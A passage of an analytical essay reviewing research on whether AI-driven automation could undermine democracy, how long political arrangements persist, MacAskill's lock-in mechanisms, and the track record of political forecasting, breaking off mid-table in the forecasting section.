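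Automation could also make democracy easier for the rich to accept. If it made the economy ten times larger, a rich person in the right-hand column would have over four times as much after the 80% tax as they had before automation with no tax. Garfinkel accepts that such people might fear redistribution less. For this to change their decision, each extra dollar would have to matter less to them as they got richer, while the other drawbacks of repression, such as the risk of dying in a revolt, still mattered. The simple model assumes instead that the rich value every extra dollar equally.

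The model also depends heavily on who the elite is. Acemoglu and Robinson explicitly leave out dictatorships that act against the rich, such as socialist ones. In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels argue that democratization comes from rising economic groups who want protection, rather than from an elite calculating how much the poor would tax it. The owner of an AI company may have more to fear from a president who can seize the company than from voters who can tax it. If so, some of the richest people in an automated economy would want independent courts and a strong legislature. They would have less reason to want everyone to vote, so automation might damage elections more than it damages checks on the executive, which V-Dem scores separately.

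Most rich countries already have democracy, so the more urgent question is whether an elite could take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model lets the rich stage a coup. The poor would like to prevent one by promising low taxes, but nobody can hold them to the promise. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship, as Argentina did, with coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a coup always succeeds if enough of the elite takes part. But soldiers and officials also have to obey, and plotters cannot be sure that they will. An army of machines that follows whoever holds the passwords would make the assumption much more realistic.

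Even so, democracy may not collapse when the reasons to support it weaken. When a commenter argued that established democracies reinforce themselves through habits, identities and institutions, Garfinkel doubted that this could preserve them for centuries after the original conditions had gone. That is reasonable, but if the transition takes five years, ten years of inertia would be enough to carry a democracy through it.

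### Soldiers, workers and information

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) extends the argument by reviewing research on why democracies appeared and why they have done well since. He links their appearance to growing equality, mass armies and the need for educated workers. They lasted partly because they were often richer, won more of their wars and made better use of information. He thinks AI could weaken all these advantages.

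His most useful addition is the role of war. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars, when governments needed ordinary men to fight and ordinary taxpayers to fund them. A government that fights with drones would need fewer soldiers and have less reason to reward them with political rights, although it might still need citizens' taxes. Information could matter too. The Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy partly because its central planners could not process enough information. AI might solve that problem for a future dictator, who would also face fewer privacy rules.

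Von Knebel describes two likely routes to autocracy. In the economic one, rising inequality makes redistribution more expensive for elites just as they stop needing workers. The elites block redistribution, so inequality grows further and democracy becomes even more expensive for them. In the military one, governments stop needing soldiers and can prevent revolts more easily. The resulting autocracies might be fairly comfortable to live in. He compares them to the Gulf states, which can pay for public services with oil money, and suspects that such regimes could be especially stable because people might support them.

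His evidence makes these routes plausible but does not show how likely they are. He reviewed existing literature and collected no new data, and he admits that modern democracy is so young that samples are small and other causes are hard to rule out. He found no conclusive evidence about how AI affects inequality. Some researchers expect inequality to rise, but an OECD report suggested that AI may reduce it within occupations. Research is also divided on whether democracies innovate more. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no link.

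Garfinkel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, although this is a central part of the theory he is extending. His evidence is that civilian gun ownership has little correlation with democracy. Libyans were fairly well armed under Muammar Gaddafi, but they needed NATO's air force to overthrow him. This is a weak test, because strikes and riots can frighten a government without many guns. Elsewhere in the paper, he cites Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. If fear of revolt was not the main cause, automated policing matters less than Garfinkel thinks, and automated armies and workplaces matter more.

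Technology may also make repression harder. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. Cheap drones could then give a dissatisfied population, though in a frightening way, some of the bargaining power people lost when they were no longer needed as workers and soldiers.

### The income threshold

Modernization theory starts from the same link between industry and democracy but gives a more hopeful forecast. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, asked whether development creates democracies or only helps existing ones survive. Using data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, they found that poor democracies fell often, but no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was about $6,000 in 1985 dollars.

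Przeworski and Limongi did not find that growing richer made a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy. Boix and Stokes illustrate this with two dictatorships in 1985, Chile (income per person of $3,400) and Benin ($1,108). On Przeworski and Limongi's account, Chile's higher income did not make it more likely to democratize. Boix and Stokes disagree, but the dispute matters less for countries that are already democracies, where the important finding is that income protected democracy.

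A record with no failures does not prove there is no risk. Suppose researchers followed 30 rich democracies for 25 years each and none fell. If the true risk for each country was 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, a rich democracy would have about a 4% chance of falling within ten years and an 11% chance within thirty.

In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman covers a longer period than the earlier work and considers a country's experience of democracy as well as its income. He finds that democracies are much more likely to survive if they are economically advanced and have been democratic for a long time. For a country with the income and political history of the United States, he describes the odds of a return to authoritarian rule as "extremely low", and far lower than in any democracy that has failed.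 He finds little evidence that falling public support for democracy or weakening norms among politicians have caused past breakdowns, though both may be bad in themselves.

Treisman's estimate for the United States is an extrapolation. If democracy has never failed in a country so rich and with so long a democratic history, the estimate assumes that risk keeps falling as income and democratic history increase beyond the levels at which democracies have failed. That may be correct, but the data cannot confirm it. Treisman accepts that his forecasts hold only if past trends and mechanisms continue.

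His view is compatible with the recent rise in democratic failures found by Diamond (2020), another political scientist. Diamond divided the period since 1976 into 11-year segments and found that the rate of democratic failure was 14% in the first, under 11% in the next two, and 18% in 2009–19. The last figure, equivalent to about 1.8% a year, is an average for all democracies. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) argues that the lower incomes and untested institutions of many newer democracies explain the recent decline well. The average risk can therefore be higher while the risk in a rich, old democracy is very low.

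Acemoglu and Robinson themselves, writing with two colleagues, pose a more serious challenge. *Income and Democracy* (2009) raises the possibility that some other factor, such as a colonial history that produced secure property and limited government, might make countries both rich and democratic. To test this, they compared countries with their own pasts instead of with one another, so that lasting differences between countries could not produce the result. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* reports that, with this approach, high income neither brings about democracy nor prevents its breakdown. If that is right, a rich democracy may still be fairly safe, but because of its history rather than its income, which is only a sign of that history.

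Regional evidence also suggests that the threshold is less general than it looks. *Level of Development and Democracy* finds that income had only a modest effect in Latin America between 1945 and 1996, and that democracy sometimes faltered in countries with moderately high incomes. The years Przeworski and Limongi studied also exclude the worst period for democracy. According to *Why Democracies Survive*, nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators and occupying armies in the two decades or so after the early 1920s. Treisman's list of breakdowns includes Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, wealthy democracies that fell because Germany invaded them. If AI gave one country a large military lead during the transition, wealthy democracies could face that danger again.

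Von Knebel also cites research by Boese and colleagues showing that economic development makes autocratization less likely to begin but gives no protection once it has begun. They found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to autocratize avoid breakdown. High income is therefore less reassuring for a country that is already autocratizing, as V-Dem judges the United States to be. But few rich countries have autocratized, so the finding may not apply well to them.

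The biggest problem for modernization theory is that a fully automated economy could be very rich without needing its people. Oil states can already have high incomes without democracy, perhaps because their governments depend on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work and taxes. If AI provides revenue in the same way, the income threshold could stop applying just as incomes rise further above it than ever. The comparison isn't perfect, since software can move across borders and oil fields can't, but data centres and power stations are also hard to move.

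### What the next ten years could show

Garfinkel's forecast for the next few decades is closer to the modernization theorists' view than his essay's title suggests. In 2021 he guessed there was a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021, as measured by Polity, which scores governments from −10 to +10. He expected poorer countries to keep developing, and he saw no sign that automation was already an important cause of backsliding. But he made an exception for very rapid AI progress, and that exception looks much more relevant now that the AI Futures Project thinks AI may soon be able to do all white-collar work.

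Even then, citizens would not lose all their bargaining power within ten years. Strikes by office workers might have little effect, but electricians, dockworkers, nurses and soldiers would still be hard to replace until robots could do their jobs. If Garfinkel's theory is right, democracy should therefore weaken most where governments and companies have gone furthest in replacing people, and after they have done so. If rich democracies collapse while workers and soldiers are still essential, something else is responsible. If labour loses most of its value and those democracies remain healthy for another decade or two, his theory is probably wrong. Von Knebel's military route similarly implies that democracy should weaken after armies and policing are automated, whatever happens to wages.

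Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that unequal democracies are in the most danger over the next decade and that the attacks on them should come from the rich. If poorer voters support leaders who weaken the courts while business owners defend the courts, the model is missing the main cause. Recent history already fits the model poorly. Treisman finds that coups have become rarer and that elected leaders now end more democracies. Among countries that lost Freedom House's "free" rating since 1972, incumbents were responsible in 76% of cases and coups in 23%. The rich might be helping those incumbents, but that is a different process from the coup in the model.

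Modernization theory makes the clearest prediction, which is that democracies should fail over the next ten years mainly in poor countries and in those with little democratic experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 30 rich, old democracies, and that each has a yearly risk of failure of either 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 200. The chance that at least one fails within the decade is about 10% at the lower risk and about 78% at the higher. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely beforehand should be about 89% confident in the higher one after seeing a failure, or about 80% confident in the lower one after ten years without a failure.

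Forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, because the datasets can give strange results. Garfinkel noted in 2021 that Polity rated the United States as less democratic than it had been in 1845, when slavery was legal. A country could also fall on one index and remain a democracy on another, so each side could claim to be right.

However, a decade in which rich democracies survived would not refute Garfinkel if full automation had not yet arrived. Modernization theory is the better guide to which countries will still be democracies when the transition begins, especially if it begins within a few years. Garfinkel's argument applies more to the period after machines have replaced most workers and soldiers, when the economy no longer resembles the historical economies behind the income threshold. Both forecasts could be correct if rich democracies enter the transition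 intact and then lose their economic support during it.

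## The dispute over whether politics at the transition lasts

If rich democracies are still democratic when they enter the transition, the people living through it will benefit, but the difference may no longer be noticeable a thousand years later. Some philosophers expect the effects of political arrangements to fade, as nearly all of them have so far. MacAskill and others think that advanced AI could make them last. Human politics may also matter less than either view implies, because the outcome could depend on whether people can control AI at all, or on competition that no government can stop.

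### How effects wash out

In a hypothetical world, a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming an autocracy each year, and an autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy. One country starts as a democracy and its neighbour starts as an autocracy. After 100 years, the first has about a 68% chance of being a democracy and the second about 63%. After 300 years, both have about a 67% chance, and where they started makes almost no difference. By then the first country has had, on average, about 33 more years of democracy than its neighbour, and that gap stays about the same however much longer they last.

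The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a similar model to ask whether people today can predictably improve the distant future. Suppose that an action raises the probability of some better state of the world by *p*, and that each year in that state is worth *v* more than a year outside it. Random later events cancel the difference at a constant rate *r*. If people never settle other stars, the expected value of the action is

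$$EV = p\,v\int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\,dt$$

The term *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by year *t*, and *t<sub>f</sub>* is the date when civilisation must end, which Tarsney cautiously puts 500 million years away. Good events can cancel an effect as well as bad ones. A coup that destroys a democracy cancels the effect of having created it, and so does a revolution that would have created the same democracy anyway. In the imaginary world above, *r* is therefore 3% a year, the sum of the two risks. The integral is about 33 years, with about 95% of that coming from the first century and almost none from after the first 300 years.

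As an example, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately made most of his assumptions unfavourable to the first option. On those assumptions, and with no space settlement, preventing extinction does more good only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. If people spread through space, the stakes grow over time, and the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. If they stay in the Solar System, but the money is 5,000 times as effective and civilisation produces 100 times as much value as it does now, the threshold is about 0.6% a year. The result therefore depends heavily on *r*, and the model doesn't settle whether the distant future should dominate people's decisions.

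For politics, *r* is probably high. Tarsney thinks the effects of reforming institutions are easier to undo than those of preventing extinction, and that people who miss one chance at a reform can more easily achieve it later. His model also starts a thousand years from now, so *p* has to include the chance that an effect lasts until then. If events cancel an effect at a rate of 1% a year, its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 22,000.

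Economists who study historical persistence have found what look like much lower rates. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon linked low trust among some Africans today to the slave trade, which ended well over a century ago. Other studies trace modern incomes or attitudes to colonial borders, old labour systems and medieval massacres.

The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that the statistics behind many of these findings are unreliable. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so a map of almost any historical event can match a map of a modern outcome by chance. Suppose a study has 100 districts in ten groups of ten nearly identical neighbours. It effectively has about ten observations, and its standard errors are about three times too small. A result that looks overwhelming at four standard errors from zero would really be only about 1.3 away, which is weak evidence.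 When Kelly replaced the historical variables in published studies with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern, the noise often explained the modern outcomes about as well.

Kelly's criticism doesn't rule out lasting historical effects, and some of the studies may withstand it. But even if all of them were right, they would show only that effects last for centuries. An effect that halves every 300 years shrinks to about a thousandth in 3,000 years. So the historical record mostly supports wash-out, as long as the future resembles the past.

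Many people who accept this make an exception for extinction, because an extinct species stays extinct. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly change which civilisation lives here, not whether one does. An AI that killed everyone would probably also go on to build a civilisation, so anyone who thinks AI takeover would be bad for the long-run future is already predicting that one far-future civilisation would be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction but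 refuse to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China.

This is a good argument against people who worry about the long-run effects of AI takeover but dismiss those of politics. It doesn't refute someone who thinks later events would cancel the effects of both. A sceptic could also say that an AI's values would differ from ours far more than Chinese and American values differ from each other, and so would be easier to judge. To show that political effects can last, MacAskill needs to explain what would stop later events from cancelling them.

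### What counts as lock-in

The term "lock-in" suggests a situation that nobody can escape. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because a ruler might be able to change society at any time but never want to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

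A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its system of government might later change beyond recognition. This would still count as lock-in if the range of systems it could eventually become was much smaller than before. The definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

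MacAskill therefore relies more on a related idea, persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for much of civilisation's future, and predictably changes the expected value of that future. A constitution would count only if it met all three conditions. A piece of rustproof metal buried deep underground could stay there for a million years, as Tarsney points out, but it makes no difference to anyone. Writing has lasted for thousands of years and matters enormously, but several societies invented it independently, so no single inventor made much long-run difference.

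### What could make power last

Past rulers lost control of the future partly because they died, could not choose what the next generation would believe, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign enemies also disrupted their plans. MacAskill thinks technology could remove each of these obstacles, and that much of this technology could arrive within years or decades if AI causes explosive progress.

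His most important mechanism is an institution that AGI enforces. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AGI to enforce the constitution and make every military and police robot obey that AGI. It could also store copies of the original AGI in many places, so that no single disaster would destroy them all. Because the working AGIs would keep learning and their goals might drift, the government could reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

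The arrangement requires people to give an AGI exactly the goals they want, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Checking the working AGIs against the original also wouldn't catch every mistake, because they all share the same flaws and a clever but false argument may mislead them all. The government could forbid its AGIs to consider unfamiliar arguments, but they might then handle new situations badly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that very stable institutions would be feasible, which is a weaker claim than that anyone will build them.

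Two rival countries could also build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows why verification may be difficult. Contestants had to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country that wanted to cheat on an AGI-enforced treaty would have far more code to hide a trick in, though its rival might also have far better tools for finding it.

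Death is another obstacle that technology might remove. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then putting copies of himself in the Politburo, the police and the army. Medical progress that stopped ageing could have a similar effect. Either technology would protect a ruler from the problem of succession, but not from stronger enemies. The copies might also quarrel, and the regime might not be stable if a rival copy commanded the army.

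Rulers who do die could still shape the people who come after them. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs, and whoever designs them will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator whose citizens were designed never to want to rebel would not need to spy on them. In democracies too, parents and voters who sincerely held the moral views of their time might make sure that every later generation shared them. Elections would offer little protection because the new voters would agree.

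Digital people might also edit the code behind their own beliefs, making themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party. Some edits would remove the wish to reverse them, as when someone chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying. Social pressure could lead many ordinary people to make such changes to prove their loyalty.

MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would reduce outside disruption. If people eventually discovered essentially all the technology there was to discover, no new invention could upset the balance of power. Superintelligent advisers would help rulers avoid mistakes, and better technology would protect them from floods and disease. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Even without one, defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another.

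MacAskill thinks this last situation is most likely in space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely, so the distribution of power when settlement begins might last. Settlement could begin soon after the transition, because by his estimate a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to launch small spacecraft towards every star in the Milky Way and every other galaxy. But defence-dominance would be permanent only if nobody ever invented a way to overcome it, as people eventually did with castles and trenches.

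Whether one government could dominate the world depends on how unevenly AI speeds up growth. MacAskill expects a country or alliance with a small lead to gain a decisive one, because each improvement in AI would accelerate the next. Assadi offers the Industrial Revolution as a loose precedent. It took Britain from about 1% of the world's economy to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country that already has 15% to something like 95%. However, several countries might speed up at almost the same time. A weaker country with nuclear weapons might also be able to resist a far richer one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but much more than a twentieth of its influence. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so any forecast that one will do so rests on theory.

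MacAskill, who doesn't claim that lock-in is certain, estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with a 50% chance of each. The variance would fall by about a third if learning how this century went moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. That would make the century very important, but even if it went badly, the future would still have about a one in five chance of turning out well.

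He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction and AI takeover, so those causes would account for more than a sixth of the original variance. Politics would be only one of them, alongside decisions about space and the design of new minds, though governments would presumably make many of those decisions. The estimate is a personal judgement, and someone who finds the mechanisms half as likely could reasonably halve it. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but they doubt that concern for the distant future would be one of those values while people still favour themselves and those close to them.

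### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably keep power for ten years. In that time they find a way to keep it for another 20 years, and in those 20 they find a way to keep it for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If it is possible, the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

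The idea depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the risk in period *k* for a government that has survived until then, the chance of holding power forever is

$$P(\text{forever}) = (1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)\cdots$$

In the invented cases below, the risk in the first period is 10%. It then stays the same, falls slowly (10% divided by the period number, giving 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), or halves every period.

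| Periods survived | Risk stays at 10% | Risk falls slowly | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 63% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 24% | 81% |
| Forever | 0% | 0% | 81% |

If the risk of losing power halves each period, the later risks add up to only another 10%, so a government that gets through the first period will probably last forever. If the risk falls slowly, the government is certain to lose power eventually, because the risks add up without limit. But it still has about a 24% chance of surviving a million periods, so it could shape a very long stretch of the future without ever reaching escape velocity.

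Halving is a strong assumption, especially if each period is twice as long as the last, as in MacAskill's illustration. The yearly risk would then have to fall by about three-quarters from each period to the next: roughly 1% in the first ten years, 0.26% in the next 20 and 0.06% in the 40 after that.

One justification for falling risk is purely statistical. Tarsney notes that if nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, a long time without one is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose that half of all governments have a 20% risk in every period and the other half are indestructible. The average risk among surviving governments starts at 10%, then falls to about 8.9% in the second period and about 1.9% after ten. It falls because most of the fragile governments have gone, not because any government has become safer. A government chosen at random at the start has a 50% chance of lasting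 forever, but only because the example assumes that half are indestructible.

MacAskill's argument depends on governments becoming less likely to fall the longer they stay in power. His mechanisms could achieve this, but each removes only some of the risk. Suppose a government has a 10% risk of falling each decade, made up of 4% from a leader's death, 3% from rebellion, 2% from foreign enemies and 1% from things nobody has thought of. It eliminates the first three risks in that order, one per decade, so its total risk falls to 6%, then 3%, then 1%. If the last 1% never goes away, it works the same way as Tarsney's constant *r*, and the government has about a 30% chance of surviving for a thousand years and practically none of surviving for ten thousand.

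So the argument depends on whether the risk from unforeseen events also keeps falling. MacAskill's best reason to think it would is technological maturity, which would leave fewer surprises. But Tarsney, who defends a constant rate of existential catastrophe, points out that most of the catastrophes people worry about now were almost unimaginable a hundred years ago and arose from growing technological power. A government in the middle of the transition would face many new technologies at once, so its risk could easily rise before it fell.

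MacAskill also argues that rulers will at least try to entrench themselves, because they always have. His examples show this, but also how often such attempts fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I banned the Mass. Pol Pot called for a purge of his party in 1978, and a Vietnamese invasion drove him from power the following January. A ruler with the technologies MacAskill describes might have avoided both failures, since death ended Mary's project and a foreign enemy ended Pol Pot's. The Albigensian Crusade is a better example of success. Pope Innocent III launched it against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and they had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

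It therefore looks possible, but far from guaranteed, that a government's influence will last a very long time after the transition. This is most plausible for a government that already has no serious rivals and has AI it can trust. A government that is merely in office when the transition begins, without those advantages, is much less likely to keep its influence permanently.

### Whether people keep control of AI

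If an AI takes over the world, the character of earlier human governments will probably make little difference to what it does. So if takeover is likely, their character matters mainly in the less likely case where people stay in charge.

Suppose the future would be worth 100 under government X and 80 under government Y if people kept control of AI, and 0 under either if AI took over. If people have a 90% chance of keeping control under either government, X is better by 18 points on average. If they have a 10% chance, X is better by 2 points. Someone very pessimistic about controlling AI could reasonably spend little time on the difference between X and Y.

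However, governments may also affect the chance of keeping control, for example by regulating AI companies or by racing a rival. If that chance were 50% under both governments, X would be better by 10 points. If it rose to 60% under X, X would be better by 20 points. In this example, a fairly small effect on control matters as much as the difference between the two human futures. The claim that alignment decides the outcome is therefore a reason to ignore politics only if politics has little effect on alignment.

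### Competition that nobody controls

Even if people keep control of their AIs, they may not control the course of history. Assadi uses the rise of farming to show how this can happen. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen farming if humanity had been able to choose collectively. But farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

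Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. In one of his examples, digital minds copy themselves and compete for work, and those that care most about their jobs gradually replace those that care about other things. In another, space fills up with whoever is most devoted to claiming more of it. Neither process would depend on whether the first digital minds or spacecraft came from a democracy.

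Under strong enough competition, a political system lasts only if it helps its country compete. If two countries started equally rich but one's political system slowed its growth by one percentage point a year, the other's economy would be about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 145 times as large after five centuries. Such competition would threaten democracy if von Knebel is right that AI could remove democracy's advantages in war and in handling information. It could just as easily eliminate an autocracy that wasted its resources on protecting the ruler.

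Recent history seems to be evidence against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power, which Assadi thinks would make them more competitive, and some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most efficient. He explains this by arguing that people are currently far richer than they need to be to survive, which allows them to do inefficient things. He also argues that technology changes so fast that the best way of organising a society at one level of technology is out of date before it has spread everywhere. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have time to eliminate the less efficient ways of organising a society.

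This makes technological maturity much less reassuring for a ruler than in MacAskill's account. MacAskill expects it to protect whoever is in power, because no new invention can disrupt their rule, while Assadi expects it to give competition time to weed out inefficient institutions. Both could be right, depending on whether anyone has stopped the competition by then. A world government could stop it, as could strong cooperation between countries or a defensive advantage so great that a country could safely ignore its rivals. These are close to MacAskill's own mechanisms: concentrated power, enforceable treaties and defence-dominance.

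Assadi turns this into a minimum probability. If competition is bound to win when all three safeguards are missing, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\; P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W)\; P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

A world government, strong cooperation or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance when the ones before it are missing should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, assuming that neither extinction nor AI takeover happens first. To get that minimum down to 1%, they would need to be about 78% confident in each safeguard. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might fail to restrain competition, or collapse. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small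 part of the time that Earth can support life.

The formula is only as reliable as its assumption that competition always wins without these safeguards. Competition might instead stay weak for a very long time, as it has in some ways over the past two centuries. But if Assadi is broadly right, governments' most lasting effect during the transition may come from whether they create one of the safeguards. A democracy that survived another 200 years while competition continued could influence the distant future less than a government that lost power after ten years but had already set up a treaty its successors could not break.

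## How accurate political forecasts have been

Knowing that a treaty or constitution could outlast the transition is more useful if someone can also predict who will have the power to write it. Popper and Kuran gave reasons to doubt that anyone can, but both allowed for some successful forecasts. Researchers have measured how often political forecasts succeed by collecting them and comparing them with what happened.

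### Scoring a forecast

Most of these studies use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - x_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 70% chance of losing the next election. If the president loses, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the president wins, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

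Because the score squares each error, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the president has a 70% chance of losing, and says so, can expect a score of 0.21. Claiming to be certain of a loss would worsen the expected score to 0.30, because the forecaster would score 1 in the 30% of cases where the president wins.

A low score can be unimpressive if the event is rare. If 2% of countries have a coup in a given year, someone who always answers 0% will score 0.02 without knowing anything about coups. A fairer test is whether forecasters score better than someone who always gives the base rate *b*. That person would score *b*(1 − *b*) on average, which is about 0.02 for events that happen 2% of the time and 0.17 for those that happen 22% of the time.

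### Forecasts of up to five years

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists for probabilities on political and economic questions, such as whether the majority party in a stable democracy's legislature would still have its majority two elections later. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) became famous for the idea that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

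*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the project's findings. Specialists did better than chance, but they struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", which could still leave it some way above chance. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked the figures in the book and found a smaller drop than he had assumed from Tetlock's claim.

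Tetlock's next project did much better. In 2010 the US government launched a geopolitical forecasting tournament for research teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probability, put some in teams and combined their forecasts. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, repeats the well-known claim that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. One of his two sources is the company that grew out of the project, so the claim deserves some caution.

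Martin's own analysis covers 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. He combined the forecasts by giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often, then pushed the result away from 50%:

$$\hat p = \frac{p^{1.5}}{p^{1.5} + (1-p)^{1.5}}$$

This adjustment turns a combined forecast of 70% into 78%. Moving the forecast further from 50% helps because each person usually knows only part of the relevant information. If many people independently lean the same way for different reasons, the group has better grounds for confidence than any one member.

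The combined forecast scored 0.985 on a measure of how well it distinguished events that happened from events that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is inflated because it includes forecasts made shortly before a question closed, when the answer was often obvious. Most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, and none more than 549 days ahead.

Muehlhauser describes an unpublished report from the project that groups forecasts by how early people made them. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50% about as often as if they had guessed at random. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. If their accuracy kept falling that slowly, their forecasts might still be useful several years ahead, but the project asked no questions that could test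 this.

So a good team of forecasters can probably tell us a lot about the next year's politics. For a transition that starts in 2030, the best evidence of this kind comes from Tetlock's earlier study of specialists, whose forecasts were less impressive.

### Ten and twenty-five years

Muehlhauser tried to get a longer record by checking long-range predictions from past decades, but he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but they did not define a high-IQ machine. Even precise predictions could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources his researchers found gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted people from age 15.

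Most of the predictions also came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was wrong had been confident or only guessing. There is also usually no baseline to show whether a correct prediction was difficult. Muehlhauser complains that both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting mostly trade anecdotes about famous successes or failures. Kuran's hand-picked revolutions have the same problem.

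Tetlock had by then collected a small set of forecasts without these faults. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and changes to borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or civil war.

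The table below shows Brier scores for the two subjects, from Tetlock and colleagues. The "base rate" row is the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew how many changes there would be, but not where.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Share of cases with a change | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
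| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
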